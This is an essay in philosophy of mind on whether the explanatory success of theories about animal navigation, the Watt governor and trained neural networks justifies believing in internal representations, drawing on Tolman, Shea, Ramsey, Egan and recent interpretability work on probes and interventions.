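# Whether Explanatory Success Justifies Positing Internal Representations in Minds and Neural Networks

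## What is an internal representation, and what is it posited to explain?

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually outside the system, and that the system uses to guide its behaviour. Psychologists and neuroscientists posit such states to explain how people and animals perceive, remember and find their way around. Researchers who study trained neural networks now posit them too, to explain how a network can label a picture or finish a sentence when nobody wrote the steps by hand. Philosophers of mind have long disputed what justifies positing these states.

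In the classic experiment, reported in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained 56 rats to cross a round table-top and follow a raised path through several right-angled turns to a box of food. After each rat had made the full run five times, they blocked the path and added new ones radiating from the table. One led almost straight to where the food had been, and 19 of the 53 rats that made a choice (36 per cent) took it. Random choice among the twelve full-length paths would give about 8 per cent.

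A habit of making certain turns in a certain order does not predict this. An appealing explanation is that the rats had learned something about where the food was and used it when the turns stopped working. Saying that something inside the rat represents the maze means roughly that training left its brain in a state that depended on the layout, persisted after the rat could no longer see the food, and guided its choice of path. If the box had been elsewhere, the state would have been different and the rat would have run elsewhere.

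The experiment does not replicate well. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments with the maze and found a preference for the short cut in only 17 per cent. More often the animals took paths next to the old route or showed no preference. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze is poor evidence on its own, but that the wider case for "cognitive maps" in animals still holds because it rests on other behavioural and neural findings.

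*Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* (Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues, 2024) provides a sounder case. Eight mice, always starting from the same entrance, learned to find food in one of a hundred holes in the floor of a round arena, first at site A and later at site B. The experimenters then left both sites empty. Five of the eight mice went to B and then on to A, a trip that had never been rewarded. Three of those five had at some point run the same route in reverse, so it was wholly new to only two. The experiment is small, but it shows how stored locations can be useful. Suppose a mouse has retained that A is 70 cm forward and 30 cm left of the entrance, and that B is 40 cm forward and 20 cm right. Subtracting B's position from A's gives the trip from B to A, which is 30 cm forward and 50 cm left.

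Simulations show how an agent behaves without such a representation. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022), de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues tested nine rats on 25 layouts of a maze with removable floor panels, and ran artificial agents through the same layouts. One kind of agent stored only which move had led to reward at each place, and nothing about how the places connect. When a gap blocked its usual route, it tended to stay in the same region, and it often failed if the detour led away from the goal. The rats improved over the ten trials on each layout, and the agent that best matched them had learned which places tend to follow which.

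### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

Tolman claimed less than his readers usually suppose. His 1946 paper defines "this rat expects food at location L" to mean that the rat, if hungry and blocked from its trained path, will take the path pointing to L. An expectation defined this way cannot explain why the rat takes the short cut, because it is just the tendency to take it. According to *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025), even the "cognitive map" of 1948 was a metaphor for causal relations between situation and behaviour, not a map-like structure in the rat's head.

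A representational explanation in the modern sense posits an inner state that causes the behaviour and something that this state is about. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing, and the *content* is what it represents. According to Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a state has content if and only if it represents things to be a certain way, so that there is a condition under which it is accurate. On a paper map, the ink is the vehicle, and the content is that the station lies north of the river. Only the vehicle has causal effects. Neurons respond to the firing of other neurons, and the location of food can affect a mouse's muscles only through the state that represents it.

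Because a representation has a condition for accuracy, it can be wrong. *Misrepresentation* happens when a vehicle is active and the system uses it, but what it represents does not obtain. Xu and colleagues showed this in mice that had learned to find food after entering a circular arena from one side. When the entrance was moved a quarter or half turn around the circle, the mice ran to the spot at the old distance and angle from the new entrance and searched there, although they had never found food in that place. Their movement and memory were intact, and the stored location still guided their search, but it was no longer accurate.

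Representations differ from mere effects in that they can be wrong. Smoke is an effect of fire and good evidence of it, but smoke from a stage machine is not an error. Egan gives the standard philosophical example, in which cats cause a certain state in an animal, and one dark night a large rat causes it too. If the state meant "whatever causes this", it would mean "cat or large rat", and it would be correct that night and on every other occasion. To say that the animal mistook a rat for a cat, we need a content narrower than the list of the state's causes, and philosophers have had great trouble explaining what narrows it. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's claim that only a system with the capacity for error has "in its power to get things right, something approximating meaning".

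### When everything counts as a representation

Some people use the word without holding it to this test. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey (2007) complains that in many places "representation" has come to mean "little more than 'inner' or 'causally relevant' state". He asks readers to imagine a theory of some mental capacity that does without representations. Such a theory would presumably propose internal machinery whose parts go into particular states in response to particular inputs. But on a popular use of the word, those states represent those inputs, so the theory counts as representational anyway. If every possible mechanism has representations in this sense, we learn nothing about how minds in particular work by saying that they have them.

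Ramsey thinks that representations had a real explanatory role in the older theories that treated thought as the manipulation of symbols, but that they mostly have none in the newer ones, including theories built on neural networks. He compares the representations in these newer theories to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the stars turned about the Earth every day, and a solid sphere explained why they kept the same positions relative to one another. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars stood still and needed nothing to hold them in place, yet he and others kept the spheres.

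Ramsey's main target is the "receptor", a state that some outside condition reliably switches on. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains Ramsey's point that the immune system reliably reacts to infections, yet nobody thinks its job is to represent them. *Representation Re-construed* repeats his argument that if reliable causation were enough, the firing pin of a gun would represent the position of the trigger, and rusting iron would represent water. So Ramsey wants a job description, an account of what a state has to do in a system to function as a representation there. Some philosophers think he sets too strict a standard for receptors. Robert Rupert, for example, holds that a detector can be a genuine representation when it is part of a cognitive system, and that a scientific term need not match our everyday notion anyway. That may be right,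 but we would still need to explain what the cognitive system supplies that rusting iron lacks.

The complaint applies most strongly to machine learning, where engineers routinely call any pattern of activity between input and output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's later verdict that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman agrees that this loose usage is useless for theory and defends a stricter one for language models.

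It helps to know which level of description a posited representation belongs to. In a 1982 book, David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical form in which the algorithm runs. In the short-cut example, the animal computes the direction and distance to the food because a straight run takes less effort. One algorithm for this adds up the animal's movements to find its position, then subtracts that from the food's position. Another searches a stored layout for the shortest open route. The physical form is neurons, including the "place cells" that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

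Representations belong mainly to the level of the algorithm, as the things its steps operate on. Different algorithms can give the same answer but still be told apart by their mistakes. Duvelle and Grieves note that adding up movements is error-prone, so it should scatter choices over the paths on either side of the correct one. In Tolman's experiment, only five rats took either of the two paths next to path 6, the correct one, which does not look like scatter.

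### What is inside a trained network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, carried out in layers. A picture goes in as a list of brightness values, and a text goes in as lists of numbers that stand for pieces of words. Each unit in a simple layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its *activation vector*, which goes to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next piece of text.

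The weights start out random. Training consists of repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and changing every weight slightly to shrink the gap. Nobody decides what the numbers computed between input and output should stand for, and an engineer can read every one of them without knowing what any of them is for.

An activation vector fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units, often thousands, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of graph paper. A *direction* in activation space corresponds to raising some of the vector's numbers and lowering others in fixed proportion. Researchers began to study directions because single units proved hard to interpret. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the same unit often responds to several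 unrelated things. This led to the hypothesis that networks use many nearly perpendicular directions to encode more properties than they have units.

Suppose a small network steers a simulated rat, and one of its layers has just two units. In two mazes with food on the left, the activations are (3, 1) and (6, 4). In two with food on the right, they are (1, 3) and (4, 6). No cutoff on either unit alone separates left from right, but the first activation minus the second is 2 whenever the food is on the left and −2 whenever it is on the right. A *probe* is a small model trained on labelled examples to find such a rule. Given a new activation of (5, 2), a probe that had learned this rule would compute a difference of 3 and output "left".

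In an *intervention*, researchers change a layer's activations and observe the output. For example, if the food is on the left and the activations are (3, 1), they can add (−2, 2) to get (1, 3), then run the remaining layers. If the simulated rat now turns right, the later layers were relying on something the change disturbed. As a check, the researchers can add (2, 2) instead. This gives (5, 3), which leaves the difference between the activations at 2, and the rat should still turn left. If neither change affects the turn, the probe has detected information that is in the layer but that the network does not use for this turn.

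People in the field would call what the probe has found a "feature", but that word is ambiguous. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes means a component of the network, such as a unit or a direction (the vehicle), and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge (the content). A forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, finds both uses in two well-known interpretability papers. In one of them, by Chris Olah and colleagues (2020), features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but elsewhere the "dog related features" include heads, which belong to dogs. The ambiguity matters because "the model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can sound like one discovery, when it claims both that a direction behaves in a certain way and that this direction represents the bridge. Evidence for the first claim may leave the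 second unsettled.

### Three questions to keep apart

Positing a representation explains something about the mice if a stored food location accounts for their behaviour, including their searches in the wrong place, better than habits or smells would. Xu and colleagues addressed some of the rival explanations directly, for example by training mice in total darkness with odour cues removed.

One can accept that positing a representation explains something without concluding that the representation is real. According to Delmore, Tolman kept using his theoretical terms for the rest of his career while insisting that they were "merely an aid to thinking". Ptolemy's spheres also explained something, even though they didn't exist.

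There is also the question of what gives a representation one content rather than another. The state that guides a mouse to food might represent a place in the arena, a distance and angle from the entrance, or only a stretch of running still to do. Philosophers disagree in the same way about the frog, whose visual system triggers a tongue flick when something small and dark passes. The state responsible might mean *fly*, *frog food*, or *small dark moving thing*. All parties can agree that the state exists and that it causes the tongue to move. Egan, for instance, is a realist about vehicles who thinks that the choice among such contents depends partly on what the scientist is trying to explain.

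## When does a representational explanation capture more than its rivals?

An animal can reach some outcomes from many starting points and despite obstacles. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) introduces such outcomes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* with the example of a squirrel raiding a bird feeder. The squirrel may crawl along a thin branch, wobble in the wind, recover, get past a collar meant to keep it out, and take the nuts. If it falls, it can try again from the ground.

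We could give a physical explanation of each attempt a squirrel makes to get nuts from a feeder. Light from the feeder makes a pattern on the retina, nerves fire, and muscles contract. From another branch, the light makes a different pattern and the muscles contract in a different order, so each attempt needs its own account. An explanation in terms of goals and places is much shorter. The squirrel is after the nuts, keeps track of where they are, and moves to get closer to them. This explanation also covers attempts from branches the squirrel has never tried.

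Shea does not conclude from the squirrel's persistence alone that it has representations. People readily see goals, even in the movements of geometric shapes, and some outcomes are robust without anything representing them. For example, a plant that scatters seeds in every direction will get some into a sunny gap in the forest without registering where the gap is. A representational explanation has to add that something inside the animal keeps track of a thing in the world across all the different routes.

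Shea calls this "bridging". In one of his examples, a monkey has learned to choose the larger of two collections of objects. Activity in part of its parietal cortex increases with the number of objects, whether the monkey sees or hears them, and the monkey can reach for its choice with many different movements. "It picks the side with the higher number" describes a real regularity. If we looked only at what happens at the monkey's senses and muscles, we would have a long list of unlike cases and no obvious reason to group them.

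### Four demands

The case for positing a representation is strongest when the explanation meets four demands:

1. Unification: it covers physically different cases that a rival would have to list separately. Shea's argument from bridging rests on this.
2. Success and error: the system tends to succeed when the vehicle is accurate, and it fails in a way that fits the content when the vehicle is inaccurate. Shea treats this as the characteristic pattern of representational explanation.
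3. Intervention: changing the vehicle changes behaviour in the way its content predicts. The philosopher Rosa Cao defends this demand.
4. No simpler rival: no simpler description explains the behaviour equally well. Shea asks for an explanation better than we could give without representations, and William Ramsey's complaints about loose uses of the word come from the same concern.

Shea's toy machine illustrates the demands. It moves back and forth along a line and recharges its battery at one point. One internal register tracks its position and another holds a target. The machine subtracts the position reading from the target, and the result sets the speed and direction of its wheels.

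The same explanation covers journeys from different starting points. Suppose the charger is at 10 metres. If the machine starts at 3 metres, the difference is 7 and it drives forward. If it starts at 14 metres, the difference is −4 and it backs up. In both cases it stops at 10, where the difference is zero, and it comes back if someone pushes it away.

Suppose a fault makes the position reading 2 metres too high. The reading reaches 10 when the machine is really at 8, so the machine stops there and its battery runs down. Saying that the register misrepresents the machine's position by 2 metres explains why the machine failed and where it stopped. To test the other register, an experimenter could repair the fault and change the target to 6. If that register represents the place to go, the machine should drive to the 6-metre mark, whichever side it starts from. If the machine merely slowed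 down or shook, the experimenter would have shown that the register affects its movement, but not that the register represents a destination.

In more complicated systems, errors should also spread in a particular direction. Shea considers a visual process that first registers the colour and motion of small patches, then uses these to work out how whole surfaces are moving. A mistake about a patch will probably lead to a mistake about the surface, but if processing runs only forward, a mistake that arises at the later stage will not change how the patches were registered. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if contents were only a convenient summary of the system's outward behaviour.

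In *Representation and mental representation*, Rupert (2018) proposes a requirement close to the intervention demand. On Rupert's account, a state becomes a mental representation partly because it affects behaviour concerning the things it represents. A state that represents food, for example, should affect what the animal does about food. Requiring this specific effect on behaviour is useful because nearly any damage to a brain or a machine changes what it does.

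A representational theory can unify different neural structures or different stimuli. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* points out that different neural structures can count as the same vehicle if the rest of the system treats them alike. Psychologists can then state generalisations that they would miss if they described only the neurons. That is a good reason to believe in vehicles, but it doesn't settle what the vehicles represent. Bridging different stimuli bears more directly on content, since what the monkey's various sights and sounds have in common is the number of objects in the world.

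A good representational posit has to apply widely and also support predictions, including predictions about mistakes. Shea remarks that "physical object under 10 kg" applies to a huge number of things but tells us almost nothing else about them.

### The rival that is always available

If vehicles are physical states, there is always a causal explanation that leaves out their content. The world affects the senses, the senses affect inner states, the inner states move the muscles, and the muscles change the world. Shea calls this a "factorized" explanation, and it is the main rival to a representational explanation.

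Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, compares the account of a system's internal workings to a wiring diagram. The diagram would be equally true if the system were moved to a quite different environment, so it cannot by itself explain how the system copes with its actual one. Labelling the parts with contents connects them to that environment. A defender of a non-representational explanation can instead add the outside causes and effects to the diagram. Whether leaving out the contents then loses anything depends on how many routes there are between the inner states and the world.

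In a rifle, a single chain of causes leads to the shot. A finger pulls the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, the pin ignites the charge, and the bullet flies out. We could say that the moving pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this only gives a new name to one link in the chain. Shea reaches the same verdict about certain bacteria that philosophers have often used as a simple example of representation. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them towards water without oxygen. The field turns the bacterium, even a dead one, and a living bacterium swims the way it is pointing.

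Some philosophers require representations to explain something that nothing else could, not just to provide a better explanation. Shea thinks this is too strict. The same requirement would rule out most explanations in biology, since a complete molecular account is always available in principle, yet people still explain things in terms of hearts.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey asks what a component does that makes it a representation. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, explains this challenge by comparison with the heart. When a scientist says the heart is a pump that moves blood around the body, we know what the heart has to do and can check whether it does. Someone who says a brain state is a representation should similarly explain how the state stands in for something else, roughly as a map or a fuel gauge does.

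Ramsey thinks receptors fail this test, because a reliable link in a causal chain need not stand in for anything. Of the kinds of posit Ramsey examines, only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind survive, according to Tonneau (2011) in *Metaphor and Truth*.

The rifle example shows why the challenge is needed alongside experimental tests. If you push the firing pin forward by hand, the gun fires, just as it does when someone pulls the trigger. So the pin passes a simple intervention test for the content "someone has pulled the trigger". But it fails as a representation, because the causal chain already explains everything this content was supposed to explain.

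Rupert replies that some detectors are mental representations, but only if they belong to a system that produces intelligent behaviour and owe their role to distinctively cognitive processes, such as the adjustment of a network's weights in response to its errors. The firing pin meets neither condition. This is a reasonable way to keep counting some detectors as representations, but it makes the comparison with rival explanations more important. If a model would work just as well with its detectors described as causal links, Ramsey can still say that calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation.

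### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and upward, and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows and the arms drop again.

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computational governor. The computational one would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. It would need an internal symbol for the speed, because its steps operate on that symbol. Watt's governor does the same task with no such steps, and van Gelder suggested that minds may work more like Watt's device. He gave this equation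 for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is a gearing constant, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r is a constant for friction at the hinges. The left side is the angular acceleration of the arms. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. Another equation describes how the engine's speed changes, and it includes the throttle setting, which depends on θ. The speed and the angle are therefore *coupled*, meaning that each affects how the other changes.

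When the engine runs steadily and the arms have settled, the acceleration and friction terms are zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(ln²ω²). If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at the same rate as the engine, the arms hang at about 39 degrees at 48 turns a minute and about 57 degrees at 57 turns a minute. The angle might seem to represent the speed, because anyone who knew the formula could read the speed off the angle.

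Van Gelder thought this was a mistake. The formula holds only once the system has settled. If the load on the engine suddenly drops, the engine speeds up, and the arms are already changing its speed while they catch up. He argued that the idea of one thing representing another is too crude for this continuous mutual influence, and that the equations describe it completely.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does stand in for the engine's speed, because the valve mechanism uses it that way. The turning flywheel cannot set the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could respond to. Bechtel does not consider the delay a serious problem, because a stand-in can be out of date. If the arms are still low when the engine is already running fast, we can describe this as a brief error.

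Van Gelder's equations alone do not settle whether the governor's arm angle is a representation. Shea sees no reason why the changing quantities in a dynamical system could not be vehicles of representation. He imagines a walking animal in which the timing difference between the two legs' rhythms is an instruction to speed up or slow down. We therefore have to judge the governor by what we gain from calling its arm angle a representation.

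Watt's governor does fairly well on success and error. Watt designed it to keep the engine's speed steady, so we can clearly tell when it works and when it fails. If a hinge sticks with the arms low, the valve stays open and the engine runs too fast, as we would expect if the arms were wrongly indicating a low speed. The governor also passes the intervention test. If you lift the arms while the engine is running at the right speed, the valve closes and the engine slows, just as it would if the engine had been going too fast.

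Describing a steam engine's governor as representing engine speed unifies no more cases than a mechanical description does. An engine may speed up because someone has stoked the fire or disconnected a loom, and the governor responds in the same way to both. Both causes reach the governor's arms through the speed of a single spindle, and the arms act on the engine through a single valve, so a mechanical description in terms of spindle speed covers the same cases without needing a representation to link them.

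The representational explanation of the governor also has a better rival in the equations, which predict everything it predicts as well as how quickly the engine will settle and whether it will keep overshooting. So it meets the demands about error and intervention but fails the other two. Bechtel is right that his description tells us what the arms are for, and it may be the easiest way to explain the device to a beginner. But the representational explanation of the monkey's sense of number achieves more, because there the shorter description picks out a regularity that the longer one obscures.

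Some cases fall in between. Shea describes a thermostat that controls both a radiator and an air vent, using one sensor for sunlight and another for the expansion of a material in the heat. Because it has two inputs and two outputs, there is some bridging. On Shea's theory its states do have content, but he admits that mentioning this content gives little or no benefit over the causal explanation. He can hold both views because he thinks content depends on facts about the system and its history, not on its usefulness to us.

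### Can content explain success if success defines it?

Many theories of content make the demand about success look too easy to meet. According to *teleosemantics*, a state represents the condition that explains why the behaviour it prompted succeeded in the past. Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* gives the example of the white-browed scrubwren, a small bird that makes a trilling call when a predator approaches. Other scrubwrens flee when they hear it. Fleeing was worth the effort only when there was danger, so the call means that there is danger.

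Suppose a scrubwren flees at the call and escapes a hawk. Explaining its success by saying that the call was true seems circular. On this theory, the call is true when the condition under which fleeing has succeeded is present, so the explanation seems to be that the bird succeeded because it was in the sort of situation where such behaviour succeeds. This resembles the explanation given by Molière's doctor, who said that a drug puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue".

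Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote in 1996 that if the match between a representation and the world is to explain success, it "must be conceptually distinct from the fact of success". Theories that define content by success risk failing to meet this condition.

Artiga replies that teleosemantics defines content by past success but is meant to explain present success. We say that a heart has the function of pumping blood because of what earlier hearts did, which doesn't presuppose that a given heart will pump today. This removes the strict circularity, as Godfrey-Smith himself partly recognised. Shea still objects that this only places the present escape in a pattern with earlier escapes, without explaining why true calls lead to success.

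Shea's own remedy is to require that a representation also correlate with what it represents, or correspond to it in structure. Artiga objects that correlations are too easy to find. Males of one firefly species respond to the flashes of willing females, but a predatory species imitates those flashes and eats the males that come. The male's inner state therefore correlates with the presence of predators as well as mates. The correlation is also the same whether a particular signal is true or false, so it is hard to see how it could explain why the true ones succeed. Shea could answer this last objection by saying that a particular success happens because the represented condition obtained on that occasion, while the correlation explains why the success was more than luck.

 

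Justin Fisher takes the opposite view in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success*. He argues that attributing content can explain success well, but only if we accept a theory that links content to success. A bunch of keys shows how a label that depends on success can still be informative. Suppose a caretaker labels each key with the door it has opened in the past. If she gets into the cellar today, the fact that she used the key marked "cellar" at the cellar door helps explain why. We can also infer that the same key would have failed at the attic. But we can't learn from the label how the key's notches move the pins, so anyone interested in the mechanism, as Shea is, will need to look inside the lock.

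The worry about circularity is weakest where a system can produce representations it has never used before. A honeybee signals the direction of nectar to other bees by the angle of its dance, and the distance by the number of waggles. Artiga points out that a bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before. That dance has no past successes, so its content must come from the general rule that relates dances to places. If the other bees then find nectar at the place the rule gives, the accuracy of the dance helps explain why they found it.

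Representational content that comes from past success can also predict failure. When Xu and colleagues moved the entrance, their mice searched the wrong spot, as that content predicted. No definition of content guarantees this result, because the mice could have searched the old site or searched at random.

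## Is explanatory success a reason to believe that representations exist?

Suppose that a stored food location explains what Xu's mice did better than any rival, and that this explanation meets all four demands. Many people would conclude that the mice really have a state that represents where the food is. They would reason like this:

1. Our best explanations of how people and animals perceive, remember and find their way posit inner states with content.
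2. We should believe in what our best explanations posit.
3. So there are inner states with content.

Philosophers call this an *inference to the best explanation*. A doctor reasons this way when she infers an infection from a fever and a rash. The second premise is a form of *scientific realism*, the view that our well-supported theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they mention exist. The "best" explanation here must be well supported, not just better than its rivals, because for centuries the best astronomy posited celestial spheres, which do not exist.

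Drayson (2025) argues in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* that neuroscience still needs this inference, although some philosophers think that experimenters can now observe or manipulate representations. An electrode can record a neuron's firing, but the firing counts as a representation only if it has content and plays the right role in guiding behaviour, and we need a theory to determine when it meets those conditions.

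The appeal to manipulation comes from Ian Hacking, who argued in 1983 that we can believe in electrons because physicists change other things by spraying electrons at them. Bence Nanay says the same of the representations that guide our movements. But Drayson points out that in the experiments Nanay cites, the experimenters changed the size or position of objects and only inferred a change in the brain. In a better example, researchers electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys that respond to motion in one direction, and the monkeys then moved their eyes in that direction more often. Someone who rejects representations can still accept this result as a fact about causes. The experiment meets the demand for intervention and so supports the first premise, but we still need the rest of the argument.

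### Representations as useful fictions

A *fictionalist* continues to talk about representations without believing that they exist. We can say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that he existed, and perhaps neuroscientists can say in the same way that a neuron represents a place. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, explains that the view is attractive because it keeps a useful way of talking and seems to avoid the hard problem of how brain states get their content.

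Sprevak objects that fictionalism doesn't avoid the hard problem, and that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain.

Both objections seem strong. Even in a story, some claims are true and others are false. It is right to say that the mouse's state represents the food site and wrong to say that it represents the moon, and a fictionalist who explains this difference will have most of a theory of content. Fictional things also don't cause real events, so if the mouse's representation is a fiction, something else must have caused the mouse to go to the right place.

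The fictionalist can answer that neurons produce the behavior, and that the fiction that they represent things only helps us understand what they do. But then the neurons and their connections with the world have to explain everything that content seemed to explain, and fictionalism alone gives us no reason to think they can.

### Replacing content with indication

The philosopher Gómez Sánchez tried to supply such a reason in a 2024 talk at UC Irvine, *Deflationist Cognitive Science*. Her strategy, which develops ideas from Hartry Field and Egan, is to replace every mention of truth conditions in standard computational explanations with something less problematic. One replacement is *indication*, roughly a reliable connection between a state and a condition in the world. The other is computation, understood as operations on vehicles that don't depend on what the vehicles mean. If this works,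 our best explanations don't need content, and the first premise is false.

The mouse experiment shows how an explanation might avoid appealing to representation. We can say that a mouse's state is of a type that normally occurs when food is at a certain distance and angle from the entrance, rather than that the state represents food there. The mouse's brain uses the state to compute a path. When the experimenters moved the entrance, this correlation no longer held, so the mouse ran to the wrong spot. This account predicts the same error as the representational one without calling anything false.

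Gómez Sánchez's account isn't obviously simpler, though. It still pairs each state with a condition in the world and separates normal cases from abnormal ones. A realist such as Shea, who builds content out of correlations and functions, could say that she has described content under another name. The honeybee is also hard for her strategy to handle. A dance that no bee has performed before has no past correlation with anything, so we have to say what it would indicate under the general rule for dances, which is close to saying what it means.

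Gómez Sánchez thinks her strategy undermines the usual argument for realism but not realism itself. She offers another argument for realism, based on "resource-rational analysis", which explains people's ways of thinking as good uses of limited time and computing power. She thinks the same replacements don't threaten this argument, but it needs a debatable assumption about how reliability is connected with learning.

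Even if other explanations completely replaced those that mention content, we would only lack a reason to believe in content, which isn't a reason to disbelieve in it. Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a related point against Egan in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. If scientific explanations may mention only causes, content is absent from them because of a rule about how to do science, and its absence doesn't show that content is less real than causes.

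### Idealised models

Scientists also explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they exerted no forces on one another. It works well for ordinary air, but nobody concludes that the forces are absent. In *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists have to simplify the brain drastically because it is so complex, and that we must keep this in mind when we draw philosophical conclusions from their results.

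Neuroscientists say, for example, that each place cell represents a location. This description leaves out two facts that *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* points out. The cells also tend to fire before the animal changes direction, and their firing correlates with the direction it then takes.

The success of the ideal gas law supports the existence of molecules, but not the simplifying assumption that they exert no forces on each other. So we have to work out which parts of a successful explanation to believe. One test is to add back the details the explanation left out and see whether the part in question is still needed. If a model of place cells that included the animal's turns still needed its location to predict the cells' firing, then location would not just be a product of the simplification.

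Michael Kirchhoff extends the objection from content to the vehicles themselves. Kirchhoff, in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, takes an example from Marr's theory of vision, a mathematical operation that finds edges in an image:

∇²(G ∗ I)

Here I is the brightness at each point of the image, and G is a bell-shaped curve. The asterisk stands for *convolution*, which in this case blurs the image to remove specks. The *Laplacian*, ∇², measures how the rate of change in brightness varies from point to point. The result changes sign at an edge.

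Kirchhoff objects that this operation treats brightness as continuous and free of noise, blurs over an infinite area, and has infinite precision. No brain does any of that, so the model is not literally true of the brain. He concludes that we should give up realism about computational vehicles as well as content.

Egan replied that the vehicles, such as populations of neurons, don't depend on the mathematical description, and that they "must be real or there is no explanation of the capacity". She also asked whether a pocket calculator really adds. In her view, a system can compute addition if its causal organisation maps onto addition over enough cases. For instance, the states we interpret as 53 and 47 have to lead to the state we interpret as 100. Kirchhoff answered that we might be able to interpret a system as adding even if it doesn't add. Egan asked what more adding could be, since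 "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world". Kirchhoff said he was concerned less with calculators than with applying mathematical models to biology.

Egan has the better of this exchange on whether vehicles exist, because the edge detector doesn't depend on the false assumptions to work. For a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, adding the two neighbours of each of the four inner pixels and subtracting twice the pixel's own value gives 0, 10, −10, 0. The sign changes exactly where the edge is. This crude version doesn't need infinite area or infinite precision, and neurons could do something like it. But Kirchhoff's warning still matters when scientists use the mathematics to decide *which* neural states are the vehicles, because a simplified model may group the neurons wrongly.

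### Neutrality and cautious realism

*What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* proposes postponing this question. Philosophers, including Shea and Ramsey, usually assume that representational explanations work by attributing a property to parts of the brain, so they try to define that property. The paper's alternative, "methodological nominalism", is to ask how the notion of representation helps scientists. The paper answers that it helps them build and understand models of the brain's causal structure. For example, it lets them pick out one of the many things that a place cell's firing correlates with. We can study how the notion helps scientists without deciding whether there is a property of being a representation.

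That may be a sensible order of study. But there must be some reason why picking out location is more useful than picking out the other correlates, and it presumably lies in how the brain uses these cells. If we ask how the brain uses them, we are again asking what they represent.

Chirimuuta is also neutral about whether representations exist. In *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, Coelho Mollo doubts that she can be, because she accepts that they are fruitful and may even be fundamental to explanations in cognitive science. He recommends a cautious realism, on which representational explanations distort and simplify but capture central features of how cognition works to a good approximation. He also doesn't think that simplification is their main purpose. Cognitive scientists want to know how behaviour comes to fit distant things, such as food on the far side of an arena, and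 an explanation that leaves out the relation between inner states and those things doesn't tell them that.

Chirimuuta replied that she also makes much the same point about distant things. She mainly resists the demand that psychologists justify talking about representations by reducing them to some supposedly more basic science. She would be more comfortable taking representation as basic, and she ended with "At heart, I am a realist!" Coelho Mollo agreed that cognitive science doesn't need to justify talking about representations this way.

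So they do not differ much. Cautious realism seems right about the claim that animals have inner states that track particular things, since we would expect this claim to still hold as the models become more detailed. It offers less support for claims that these states have very precise content. Coelho Mollo himself says that nothing in the world has exactly the features that scientists ascribe to representations.

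### The "no miracles" argument for neural networks

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism by arguing that it is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that theories about electrons predict so much so well.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this argument to neural networks. A trained network is a bit like a theory because it is a compact product of past data that predicts new data. Networks have been very successful at recognising images, playing Go and writing code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this success would be a miracle if the networks' activations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to things and laws in the world.

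According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), many machine-learning researchers go further, reasoning that because people use certain concepts to do these tasks, a network that does the same tasks must have developed the same concepts. This doesn't follow, because two devices can do the same task in quite different ways, as van Gelder's two governors do.

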